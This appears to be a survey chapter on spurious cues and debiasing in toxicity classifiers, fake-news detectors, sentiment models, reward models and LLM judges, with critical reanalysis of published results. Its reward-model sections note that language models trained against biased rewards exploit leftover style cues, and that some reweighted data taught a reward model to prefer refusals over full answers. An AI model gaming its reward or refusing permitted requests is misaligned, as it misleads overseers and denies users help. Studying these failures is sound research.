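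They also collected new ratings for 1,351 tweets to test whether annotators were reacting to the dialect itself. When shown only the text, annotators said 42.5% of the time that an AAE tweet could be offensive to someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the writer's likely race. The original labels therefore depend partly on what annotators did not know about the writer. The lower figures are not necessarily right, because some annotators may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

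ID accuracy is a poor measure when the labels are biased. Suppose that 20 of 100 AAE tweets are toxic, and that annotators label those 20 and another 10 harmless ones toxic. A classifier that copies the annotators scores 100%, while one that judges every tweet correctly scores 90%. The 10 mislabeled tweets are conflicting examples, but the test counts them as aligned. Changing the mix of dialects in the test would not help, because the labels would still be wrong. Khani and Liang also suspected biased labels in their toxic-comment experiment, and *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports a related bias in reward models.

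### Debiasing the classifier or correcting the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares methods that leave the labels unchanged with one that changes them. The researchers trained RoBERTa on the second set of tweets, with hateful and abusive tweets merged into a single "toxic" class. One method, learned-mixin, used a bias-only model that sees only the estimated dialect. Other methods filtered the training data and kept only a third of it. AFLite discards tweets that very simple classifiers get right, and another filter keeps the tweets on which an ordinary classifier was least confident in the correct label.

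The relabelling used GPT-3, a language model, to translate African American English (AAE) tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation non-toxic, the original tweet was relabelled non-toxic. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 toxic-labelled AAE tweets.

The table shows F1 for the toxic class and the percentage of harmless-labelled AAE tweets that each classifier flagged. The last three columns are based on 12,000 other tweets, which had no toxicity labels and came from users who had reported their race.

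| Training | F1 | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | White authors flagged | Black authors flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 1.74 |
| Learned-mixin | 92.3 | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 92.2 | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 91.9 | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 1.59 |
| Hardest third | 92.6 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 1.84 |
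| Relabelled data | 91.6 | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 1.53 |

Learned-mixin barely helped, even though its bias-only model received the dialect directly. Training on the hardest third appears to work in the second column, but on the other tweets it increased the disparity between authors, because it flagged fewer tweets from everyone and the relative drop was larger for white authors. Relabelling reduced flags on Black authors' tweets by 16% and on white authors' tweets by 4%.

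The evidence for relabelling is still weak. About 9% of the people who supplied the tweets were Black, so the figures for Black authors are probably based on about 1,100 tweets, and differences of one point mean little. Training on a random third of the data, which is not a debiasing method, lowered the ratio to 1.60. Black and white authors may also write about different things, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of dialect alone.

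Relabelling lowered F1 by 0.7 points, but Zhou and colleagues warn that this score is not fully reliable because the test labels have the same bias. The relabelled tweets make up at least 1.1% of the training set. If the test set has the same share of such tweets and the ordinary classifier agrees with the annotators on all of them, a rough calculation suggests that changing only those predictions would lower F1 by at least 1.5 points, about twice the actual loss. The whole drop could therefore consist of corrections, but better test labels would be needed to check this.

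The new labels are also imperfect; Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of them and agreed with 84%. The translations also change more than dialect. One turns "forget about yo ass" into "forget about you", which removes a swear word. Swearing is more relevant to the task than dialect is, and removing it as a cue lowers accuracy more. When the bias-only model in learned-mixin used a list of swear words, slurs and identity terms, the rate of false flags on harmless tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 44.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.4%. Some of the lost accuracy probably came from a legitimate cue, because an insult with a swear word is often worse than one without.

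### Later evidence on toxicity classifiers

More recent classifiers still have trouble with dialect and in-group language. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used model, scored African American English text as 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English text on average. This gap measures the effect of dialect alone only if the two sets of texts have the same content. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services flagged reclaimed slurs and content related to Black people too often, and missed hate expressed in coded language.

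Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that false positives and missed abuse both come from judging messages by their surface form. Making a classifier less sensitive to avoid wrongly flagging speakers of a dialect also leaves them less protected from abuse. This changes the classifier's operating point, but it will look like an improvement in a report that gives only false positives. In tests of five open systems in eleven languages, the researchers found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated on false positives alone, because a system that rarely detects abuse in a language also wrongly flags few messages in it.

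Annotators from the groups concerned could provide better test labels. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), members of eight targeted groups and outsiders rated 6,822 posts about those groups. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw, so using the targeted group's labels would not always reduce the number of posts labeled toxic. Some of the disagreement is noise, since each side supplied only about three ratings per post and agreement among annotators was moderate. The study also concerns who a post is about, not the dialect of its author. Existing classifiers agreed with the targeted groups' labels only 63.6% of the time on average, compared with about 60% for calling every post harmless, since about 40% of the posts are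 toxic.

### News detectors and the tone of reputable outlets

Fake-news detectors that use only an article's text often cannot check its facts. Reputable outlets tend to write in a balanced tone and unreliable ones in a sensational tone, so a detector can do well by learning this difference in tone. People who spread false stories can now use language models to make these stories sound like a reputable newspaper.

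Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, propose a detector called SheepDog, which uses style-agnostic training. A language model writes two further versions of each training article, one sober and one sensational, and the detector must give all three the same verdict. Training minimises

loss = L_news + L_style + L_attr

L_news is the ordinary loss on the original article. L_style is the average divergence between the detector's verdict on the original and its verdict on each rewrite, and is zero when all three verdicts match. L_attr trains the detector to predict the faults that a language model found in each fake article, such as a lack of credible sources. L_style is much closer to the definition of invariance than the independence penalties of Veitch and colleagues, because it compares versions of the same article rather than whole groups of texts.

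Wu and colleagues tested SheepDog on political news (PolitiFact), celebrity gossip (GossipCop) and a mixture of reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda (LUN). In the restyled tests, real articles read like tabloid stories and fake ones like mainstream reports, which reverses the usual link between tone and truth in every example. The table shows macro F1 for RoBERTa with ordinary training and with SheepDog. Real and fake articles are equally common, and accuracy on the original articles is within a point of macro F1.

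| Dataset | Original, ordinary | Original, SheepDog | Restyled, ordinary | Restyled, SheepDog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.4 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 81.0 |
| GossipCop | 74.1 | 75.8 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| LUN | 82.1 | 93.0 | 52.5 | 85.6 |

SheepDog did better on restyled articles and no worse on the originals. The PolitiFact test has only 90 articles, so the 4.8-point gain there amounts to about four articles per run. Nearly all of the benefit came from the rewrites. Without them, restyled scores fell to within a point of ordinary training, whereas dropping L_attr lowered scores by less than a point.

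Part of the benefit may come from training on varied wording, regardless of tone. One competing method trains BERT to make consistent predictions on copies of a text translated into another language and back. It raised BERT's score on restyled PolitiFact from 72.3 to 77.6, while SheepDog raised it to 81.4. The translation method therefore achieved more than half of SheepDog's improvement on PolitiFact, but a much smaller share on the other two datasets.

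The eleven-point gain on original LUN articles is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues explain that the publishers in LUN's test set do not appear in its training set, so a detector that has learned individual house styles fails on the new ones. If so, the "original" test is itself out-of-distribution, and the gain is what debiasing is supposed to achieve. But they also describe splitting LUN at random, which would normally put articles from the same publisher in both the training and test sets. Even if the test publishers are new, the gain could come from ignoring a publisher's usual subjects as well as its tone.

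Rewriting an article changes its tone but should keep its subject, so the restyled tests isolate style better. However, GPT-3.5 wrote every restyled test article. It also wrote SheepDog's training rewrites, so SheepDog had been trained on GPT-3.5's writing and the ordinary detector had not. When Llama 2 wrote the training rewrites instead, SheepDog's restyled scores were almost the same on PolitiFact and GossipCop, and 81.9 on LUN. This makes it less likely that SheepDog merely learned GPT-3.5's phrasing, but both sets of rewrites are still machine-written.

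### Detectors that treat machine-written text as fake

Fake news detectors can learn to treat machine writing as a sign that an article is fake. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on data in which humans had written all the real news and ChatGPT had written half of the fake news, so machine writing appeared only in fake articles. The detectors caught almost every machine-written fake article, but they also labelled most real articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased as fake.

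The remedy was to add paraphrased real news to the training data, so that machine writing appeared under both labels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of the ten detectors before and after this change.

| Detector and dataset | Human real, before | Paraphrased real, before | Paraphrased real, after | Human fake, before | Human fake, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, GossipCop++ | 80.9 | 24.2 | 90.7 | 78.0 | 84.5 |
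| DeBERTa-base, GossipCop++ | 93.0 | 41.5 | 94.9 | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, PolitiFact++ | 30.4 | 25.8 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| DeBERTa-base, PolitiFact++ | 90.2 | 39.2 | 92.8 | 43.3 | 75.3 |

Paraphrasing caused a steep drop in three of the four rows. The exception is RoBERTa-large on PolitiFact++, which rejected most real news regardless of who wrote it, so its low score on paraphrased articles is weak evidence about the effect of machine writing. After the change, every detector accepted at least 87% of paraphrased real articles. Accuracy on human-written fake news also rose in 19 of the 20 comparisons.

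Su and colleagues do not report accuracy on human-written real news after the change, so the improvement on human-written fakes could come from labelling more human-written articles fake. This happened in their simpler experiment. They trained logistic regression on measurements of style, complexity and emotion, then dropped the measurements that differed between human-written and machine-written fakes. On GossipCop++, accuracy on human-written fake news rose from 47.3% to 53.9%, but accuracy on human-written real news fell from 77.1% to 71.5%. The classifier was hardly better at telling the two apart, and its overall accuracy fell from 74.3% to 70.9%. A decision tree showed the same pattern.

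### Numeric ratings in reviews

Unlike a newspaper's tone, a score such as "8/10" in a film review is closer to content than to style, because it usually states the reviewer's opinion. But like exclamation marks in emotion detection, it is sometimes useful and sometimes misleading. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, contrast a review whose text is clearly negative despite a high score, where a classifier should follow the text, with an ambiguous one, where "8/10" is the best evidence available. They therefore propose keeping as much of the cue's influence as is justified.

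They define the effect of a rating as the average change in the probability of a positive label when only the rating changes:

effect = average of [P(positive | text, high rating) − P(positive | same text, no high rating)]

An ordinary classifier g gives a first estimate, which is too high if g mixes the rating's effect with that of the praise that usually accompanies it. The correction adds the average of α × (y − g) over the reviews, where y is the true label. The weight α is positive for reviews with a high rating and negative for the others, and it is largest in magnitude where the rating is unusual for the text. For film reviews on IMDB, the correction lowered the estimate from 72 to 53 percentage points. The true effect there is unknown, but in one test with a planted effect of 50 points, the correction reduced the average error from about 17 points to 2.

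To teach a classifier this effect, Bansal and Sharma copy each training review, add or remove the high rating, and relabel some of the copies. Suppose 90% of the reviews without a high rating are negative. Adding the rating should raise the share of positive labels by 53 points, so the method relabels about 58% of the negative copies, chosen at random, as positive. Setting the effect to zero leaves every label unchanged, which should teach the classifier to ignore the rating.

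The test used reviews that contained a score. Scores of 7, 8 or 9 were replaced with a marker and scores of 2, 3 or 4 were deleted, so a missing marker meant a low score. The score agreed with the review's sentiment about 90% of the time. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, with the two majority groups first.

| Training | Negative, low score | Positive, high score | Negative, high score | Positive, low score | All reviews |
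|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5 | 99.9 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 89.0 |
| Marker deleted | 82.0 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 69.3 | 78.7 |
| Effect set to zero | 94.6 | 97.3 | 33.3 | 46.8 | 89.3 |
| Estimated effect retained | 95.5 | 99.3 | 15.3 | 43.3 | 89.4 |

The classifier produced by ordinary training relied almost entirely on the score. The group results imply that the two minority groups make up about 12% of the test set, so following the score alone would give 88% accuracy. Deleting the score lowered overall accuracy by ten points, which supports Bansal and Sharma's claim that the score is informative, at least for a model with only 1,354 training reviews. By the weighted average from the first section, deleting the score would be better if it agreed with the sentiment in fewer than about 75% of reviews.

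Retaining the estimated effect improved accuracy on both minority groups without lowering overall accuracy. But setting the effect to zero improved them more and was just as accurate overall, so these results do not support retaining it. With DistilBERT, retention scored higher overall than zero effect (90.2% against 88.4%), but it was 16 points worse on negative reviews with a high score and 12 points worse on positive reviews with a low one.

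The "zero effect" classifier still used the score, since its accuracy on the majority groups was far higher than in the results with the marker deleted. The relabelled copies counted only a tenth as much as the original reviews in training, which was probably too little to remove the cue. The score therefore still influenced both versions, but it had less influence on the one with the lower target.

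How the method relabels copies also fits poorly with the argument for it. A rating should matter most when the text is ambiguous, but the method applies one average effect to every review and chooses which labels to change at random. Many clearly negative reviews therefore get a high score and a positive label, which trains the classifier to rely more on the score than on the text. This may be why retention did so badly on negative reviews with a high score. An estimate that varied with the text, near zero for a scathing review and large for a lukewarm one, would better match Bansal and Sharma's aim.

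## Reward models and language-model judges

A reward model is a classifier of pairs. Developers train it on human preferences and then use its scores to rank a language model's answers, or to train the language model to write answers that score higher. Each training example has a prompt, an answer that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

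P(annotator prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred, while an answer that leads by 2 points has an 88% probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. Because only the difference between the scores matters, the style cue is also a difference between the answers, such as one being longer or having a list when the other has none.

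Human preference labels are correlated with length and style. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which annotators chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

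Reward models can turn a mild imbalance in their training data into a strong preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature and leave the rest unchanged. The models they tested favoured the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time.

### RM-Bench: aligned and conflicting pairs

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, gives each prompt a correct and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Matching every correct version with every wrong one gives nine pairs. The correct answer has the richer style in the three Easy pairs, which are therefore aligned examples, and the wrong answer has it in the three Hard pairs, which are conflicting examples. The styles match in the three Normal pairs.

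Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer a lead of m points for its content, where m is negative if the model misjudges the content, and adds s points to whichever answer has the richer style. The correct answer's total lead is then m + s on Easy pairs, m on Normal pairs and m − s on Hard pairs. If debiasing removes s and changes nothing else, accuracy on all three kinds of pair should equal the old Normal accuracy.

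Wang and colleagues' ordinary reward model scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Removing only the style bonus would put all three at about 70.6%, so Easy would fall by 17 points and Hard would rise by 28. The overall score, which weights the three splits equally, would rise by 3.7 points. These estimates are approximate because a detailed answer may also expose its mistakes more than a short one. Still, some loss on Easy is a sign that the method is working. If Hard ends up above Easy, the method is penalising rich style.

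### Correcting the scores of a trained model

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares its method with two earlier corrections for length. One subtracts 0.001 points from the score for each character. The other uses regression to estimate how scores vary with length, and subtracts the estimate.

CIRM edits the reward model's internal activations. It finds the neurons whose activations rise or fall most consistently with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and words shared with the prompt. It then fixes those neurons at their median values for every answer, so they can no longer cause two answers to score differently. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench for two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion).

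| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
| GRM, length regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |

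Shinoda and colleagues criticise the earlier methods for improving results on Hard while worsening them on Easy, and credit CIRM with mostly avoiding this. Under the simple model, however, CIRM may have avoided it because it left most of the cue in place. With GRM, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank only from 41.0 to 38.6 points, and with FsfairX it grew slightly. CIRM edited 0.085% of FsfairX's neurons, compared with 1.7% of GRM's.

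Length regression on GRM came close to the ideal, with all three splits within about three points of each other. On FsfairX, the same method overcorrected badly. It had the highest Hard score in the table only because it reversed the cue, which left the Easy score 20 points below Hard.

The length corrections also did well on RewardBench, a general benchmark of preference pairs. FsfairX's score rose from 86.7% to 90.1% with regression and to 89.7% with the penalty, but only to 86.8% with CIRM. No method changed GRM's score by more than 0.3 points.

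SteerRM, another 2026 method that needs no retraining, targets formatting. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, and suppresses the features that respond to Markdown. According to Wang and colleagues, it gained 13.2 points on Hard when its developers picked the features using samples from RM-Bench. When they used separately written pairs, the largest gain across six reward models was 10.3 points, with a loss of 5.5 on Easy and 0.2 on Normal. The second set-up is the better guide to performance on new data because the developers chose the features without using the benchmark.

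Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, remove a single direction from the representation. For length, they average the model's internal representations of wordy correct answers to maths questions, do the same for concise correct answers, and take the difference as a direction p of length 1. They then replace each representation h with

h′ = h − (p · h) p

and compute the score from h′. In an older reward model built on DeBERTa, this cut the correlation between score and length on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, from 0.61 to 0.07.

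Several newer reward models had the opposite fault of penalising length too much. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage wordiness, and the models scored some correct but wordy answers below concise wrong ones. For one of these models, the projection raised the correlation with length from 0.27 to 0.31, a change in the right direction.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but their statistical test only rules out a loss of five points or more, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The small measured loss is therefore better evidence than the test that accuracy held up. Removing a direction did not fix the bias toward agreeing with the user's opinion, because it reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as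 incorrect ones.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues change the training data, but let the model determine which pairs matter. They start from a trained reward model and sample many slightly altered copies that still fit the training data well. For each training pair and each RM-Bench split, they then calculate a susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

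If the copies that fit a pair unusually well also do unusually well on Hard, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, so giving that pair more weight should lower the loss on Hard. Wang and colleagues then set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Normal and Hard, and solved for the smallest change in the pairs' weights predicted to achieve it. About 5% of pairs received negative weights, so they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs.

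They retrained Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 reweighted Skywork pairs. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Overall accuracy barely changed (−0.4) because Easy fell by 14.0 points and Normal by 1.5. The table breaks the results down by domain, with accuracy before and after in each cell.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
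| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Maths | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, should refuse | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Safety, should answer | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

In chat, the method worked almost exactly as intended, and accuracy on Easy and Hard pairs ended up level. It had no effect in code. On safety prompts that deserve an answer, it reversed the effect of the style cue and also lowered accuracy on Normal pairs, where style favors neither response.

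Wang and colleagues traced this last failure to particular training pairs. They reasoned that discouraging length would harm pairs with a full correct answer and a brief refusal, so they searched the dataset for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help". They found 2,112 pairs in which only the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. More than a quarter had negative weights, so retraining on them taught the model to score the refusal higher.

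To test the explanation, they reset those weights to 1 and retrained. The loss on Easy pairs in this domain shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points. This is good evidence that the pairs caused most of the loss. Few debiasing methods allow such a check.

A finer target, with separate losses for each domain, avoided the collapse without this repair. It gained 10.2 points on Hard and lost 5.6 on Easy, almost the same trade-off as SteerRM's main set-up, and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. However, it lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, while the simpler target lowered it by 1.4.

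RM-Bench was both the target and the test, so the gains on Hard would probably be smaller on other data. RewardBench 2 is a more independent test, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing their settings. The weights also worked on other models, which is better evidence that they capture something about the data. Without being recalculated, they raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Reuse matters because the original calculation took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

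### Penalties and filtering

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a penalty during training. A small second network tries to tell from the reward model's representations which of the two answers is longer, and the reward model learns to make this difficult. The training objective is

preference loss + λ × (estimated information about the cue)

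Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on Hard from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered it from 88.9% to 74.9% on Easy and from 73.6% to 71.3% on Normal. Li and colleagues report that the overall score rose from 69.35% to 70.18%, its highest value. However, the three scores they list for λ = 1 average 70.1%, so the overall gain may have been negligible. On RewardBench, the strongest debiasing (λ = 10) caused a significant drop, and λ = 1 did best.

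Gains on Hard do not always come with similar losses on Easy. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a flattering phrase ("Yes, you are right.") to some of the training answers and penalised both length and flattery. Accuracy on Hard was 46.9%, compared with 39.9% under ordinary training, while accuracy on Easy was only 1.1 points lower. Accuracy on Normal was 2.3 points higher, which suggests that the reward model had also become better at judging content, although they do not report how much results vary between runs.

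Li and colleagues added format-biased examples to a set of 71,600 preference pairs. In each added pair, the two answers were identical except that one was in bold type or formatted as a list, and the formatted one was labelled as better. These additions made up only about 2% of the data, but an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture favoured bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Removing the format-biased examples brought both rates close to 50% but lowered accuracy on each of the four parts of RewardBench by 3.7 to 7.6 points.

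This loss is surprising, because a model can't learn anything about content from a pair of answers with the same content. RewardBench itself may favour formatted answers, which would lower the score of a model that doesn't use formatting as a cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because training with the information penalty removed the preference for formatting just as thoroughly and scored higher than ordinary training on three of the four parts. The result is a reason not to assume that filtering is harmless, but without repeated runs it doesn't show that filtering is generally harmful.

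### How much style should a reward model reward?

RM-Bench counts any influence of style as an error, which is reasonable when one answer is wrong. When two answers are equally correct, people may have good reasons to prefer one style, much as the score in a film review was sometimes the best evidence available. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compare reward models with people, using the majority vote of three human judgements on each of 100 rewritten pairs per feature.

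People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1%. To close the gap, Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 1,500 new pairs. In each pair, GPT-4o had rewritten the rejected answer to make it longer, vaguer or heavier in jargon, and the original chosen answer remained the correct choice. After fine-tuning, the models chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs. The rate at which they chose answers with more jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9% on average.

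However, matching the human rate is a weak standard. A model that picked the longer version in a random 33.7% of pairs would match it exactly and still disagree with people on 45% of pairs. The fine-tuned models' disagreement with people over length fell by only 3.6 points, which is well within the sampling error for 100 pairs. Disagreement fell by 15.1 points for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness, so the models probably did learn something about when people object to these.

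Lists show the risk of trying to eliminate a reward model's preference for a stylistic feature. People favoured the more structured version about as often as the reward models did, so the models had no excess preference to remove. Fine-tuning against lists raised disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%, though this change could also be sampling error.

The measured human preference for jargon depends on the method. Annotators chose the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the relevant Skywork pairs, but people chose it in only 20.9% of the controlled pairs. In natural data, an answer with technical terms may also be more expert. The rewrites in the controlled pairs separate jargon from expertise, but they may contain more jargon than anyone would naturally write. The controlled figure is more relevant for deciding how much to reward jargon itself.

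Matching human preferences can also conflict with ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Suppose people choose a list over the same content in prose 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that reproduces this preference must give lists a bonus of about 2.2 points. If every list gets the bonus, a wrong answer in a list will outscore a correct answer in prose whenever the correct answer's content scores less than 2.2 points higher. A reward model could satisfy both aims by giving the bonus only to correct answers, but none of these methods directly trains a model to do so.

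### Language models as judges

Developers also ask general language models to compare answers directly. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 such judges and 7 reward models for 12 biases. For the stylistic biases, a language model weakens a feature in the better answer and strengthens it in the worse one, creating conflicting examples. The main measure is the share of originally correct judgements that become wrong after the change.

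Two reward models with nearly identical accuracy on the original pairs, 83.1% and 83.0%, had error shares of 23.3% and 11.4%. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to robustness, as it was for the classifiers in earlier sections. Attractive formatting remained a problem even for the stronger judges. It overturned 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct judgements, compared with 5.9% for a confident tone. All of these judges are much less capable than current models.

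The measure overstates bias because it counts changes in only one direction. For the more robust of those two reward models, 288 judgements went from right to wrong, but 243 went from wrong to right. The net loss of 45 judgements out of 3,004, or 1.5 points of accuracy, was not statistically significant. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 judgements went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which is clear evidence of bias.

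Zhou and colleagues also train judges on pairs in which the worse answer carries the misleading feature. They use reinforcement learning for judges that write out a verdict and contrastive learning for those that output a score. They report that this reduces bias while "largely preserving general evaluation capability", which allows for some loss.

### Training a language model on the debiased reward

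A benchmark for reward models uses fixed answers, but a language model in training writes new ones and learns whatever raises its score. It can therefore exploit a cue that debiasing has weakened but not removed, or one that nobody tested. The most important question for reward models is whether the gains from debiasing persist during such training. Two of the studies test this directly by training language models, and a third uses the debiased reward only to choose among finished answers.

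Li and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train Llama 3.1 8B against several reward models. With their length-debiased reward, its average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions rose from 62.8% to 66.2%. With a standard reward model trained on the same preference dataset, it rose to 63.3%. Training with the length-debiased reward also shortened the model's answers in a separate test of open-ended questions, from 754 tokens to 679.

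About three quarters of the rise from 62.8% came from one benchmark, TriviaQA, where the score went from 32.6% to 55.9%. Most of the other reward models also raised the TriviaQA score to around 50%, so much of that gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The debiased version led the standard reward model by 2.9 points, which is a fairer comparison.

Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on the resulting pairs using direct preference optimisation. The table shows the percentage of the trained Llama 3 8B's answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred to its own. The adjusted rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's tendency to favour longer answers.

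| Correction to the reward model | GRM, adjusted | GRM, raw | FsfairX, adjusted | FsfairX, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 47.5 | 37.8 | 49.7 |
| Length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| Length regression | 39.8 | 47.6 | 43.1 | 47.1 |
| CIRM | 41.9 | 50.1 | 39.5 | 51.2 |

Every correction improved the adjusted rate, so some of the benefit survived training. The length penalty ranked first on the adjusted rate, and CIRM ranked first on the raw rate. CIRM raised the raw rate even though it had barely changed the RM-Bench scores. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that beat both on RM-Bench produced a language model with rates of only 40.6% and 49.6%, so a high benchmark score did not guarantee a better language model after training.

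Removing one cue may also have strengthened another. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with each of the two length corrections to GRM, its answers became shorter but used more exclamation marks, 0.66 and 0.62 per answer compared with 0.50 without a correction. The numbers are small, and this did not happen with FsfairX. But Khani and Liang's theory allows this kind of substitution.

In a test without training, Fein and colleagues used a reward model to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt. Projecting out the length direction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04 among answers to the same prompt. The accuracy of the chosen answers to maths questions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

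These tests optimized fairly lightly against the reward, using one pass over 20,000 prompts, one round of preference training, or a choice among 64 answers. A language model trained for longer is more likely to find the cues that remain. Language models also judged the open-ended answers, and they may share the reward models' bias toward length and formatting. Human ratings at several points in a long training run would therefore be a stronger test.

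## What comparisons across many models show

Most studies of debiasing compare a new method with a handful of others, but some train hundreds or thousands of models on the same dataset to see how ID and OOD accuracy are related. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models that differed in design, size, settings, amount of data and random seed, then plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. If better ID scores usually came from unreliable cues, the points would slope downward from left to right.

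Miller and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Across more than 3,000 models tested on image data, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was lower than in-distribution (ID) accuracy but rose with it in an almost straight line. For nine of the ten pairs of datasets they list, the line explained at least 94% of the variation in OOD scores. Longer training, more data or a larger model changed both accuracies but rarely moved a model off the line.

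### Why ID and OOD accuracy usually rise together

The lines are straight only after a probit transformation, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations (50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2). Miller and colleagues explain them with a simple model in which the examples of each class scatter evenly around a central point. In the new data, the distance between the classes shrinks by a factor α, the scatter grows by a factor γ, and the centres also move in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

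probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy)

The random movement has little effect, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a classifier uses. The other two changes affect every classifier in the same way. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% fall to 72%, 82% and 88%.

A reversed style cue lies along a feature that classifiers have learned to use, rather than in a random direction. Suppose a content feature and a style feature each average 1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones. A third feature is irrelevant, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. In the OOD data, the two style averages are swapped.

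| Classifier | Weight on content | Weight on style | Weight on irrelevant feature | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly trained | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 80.0% | 54.8% |
| Well trained | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 91.9% | 57.9% |
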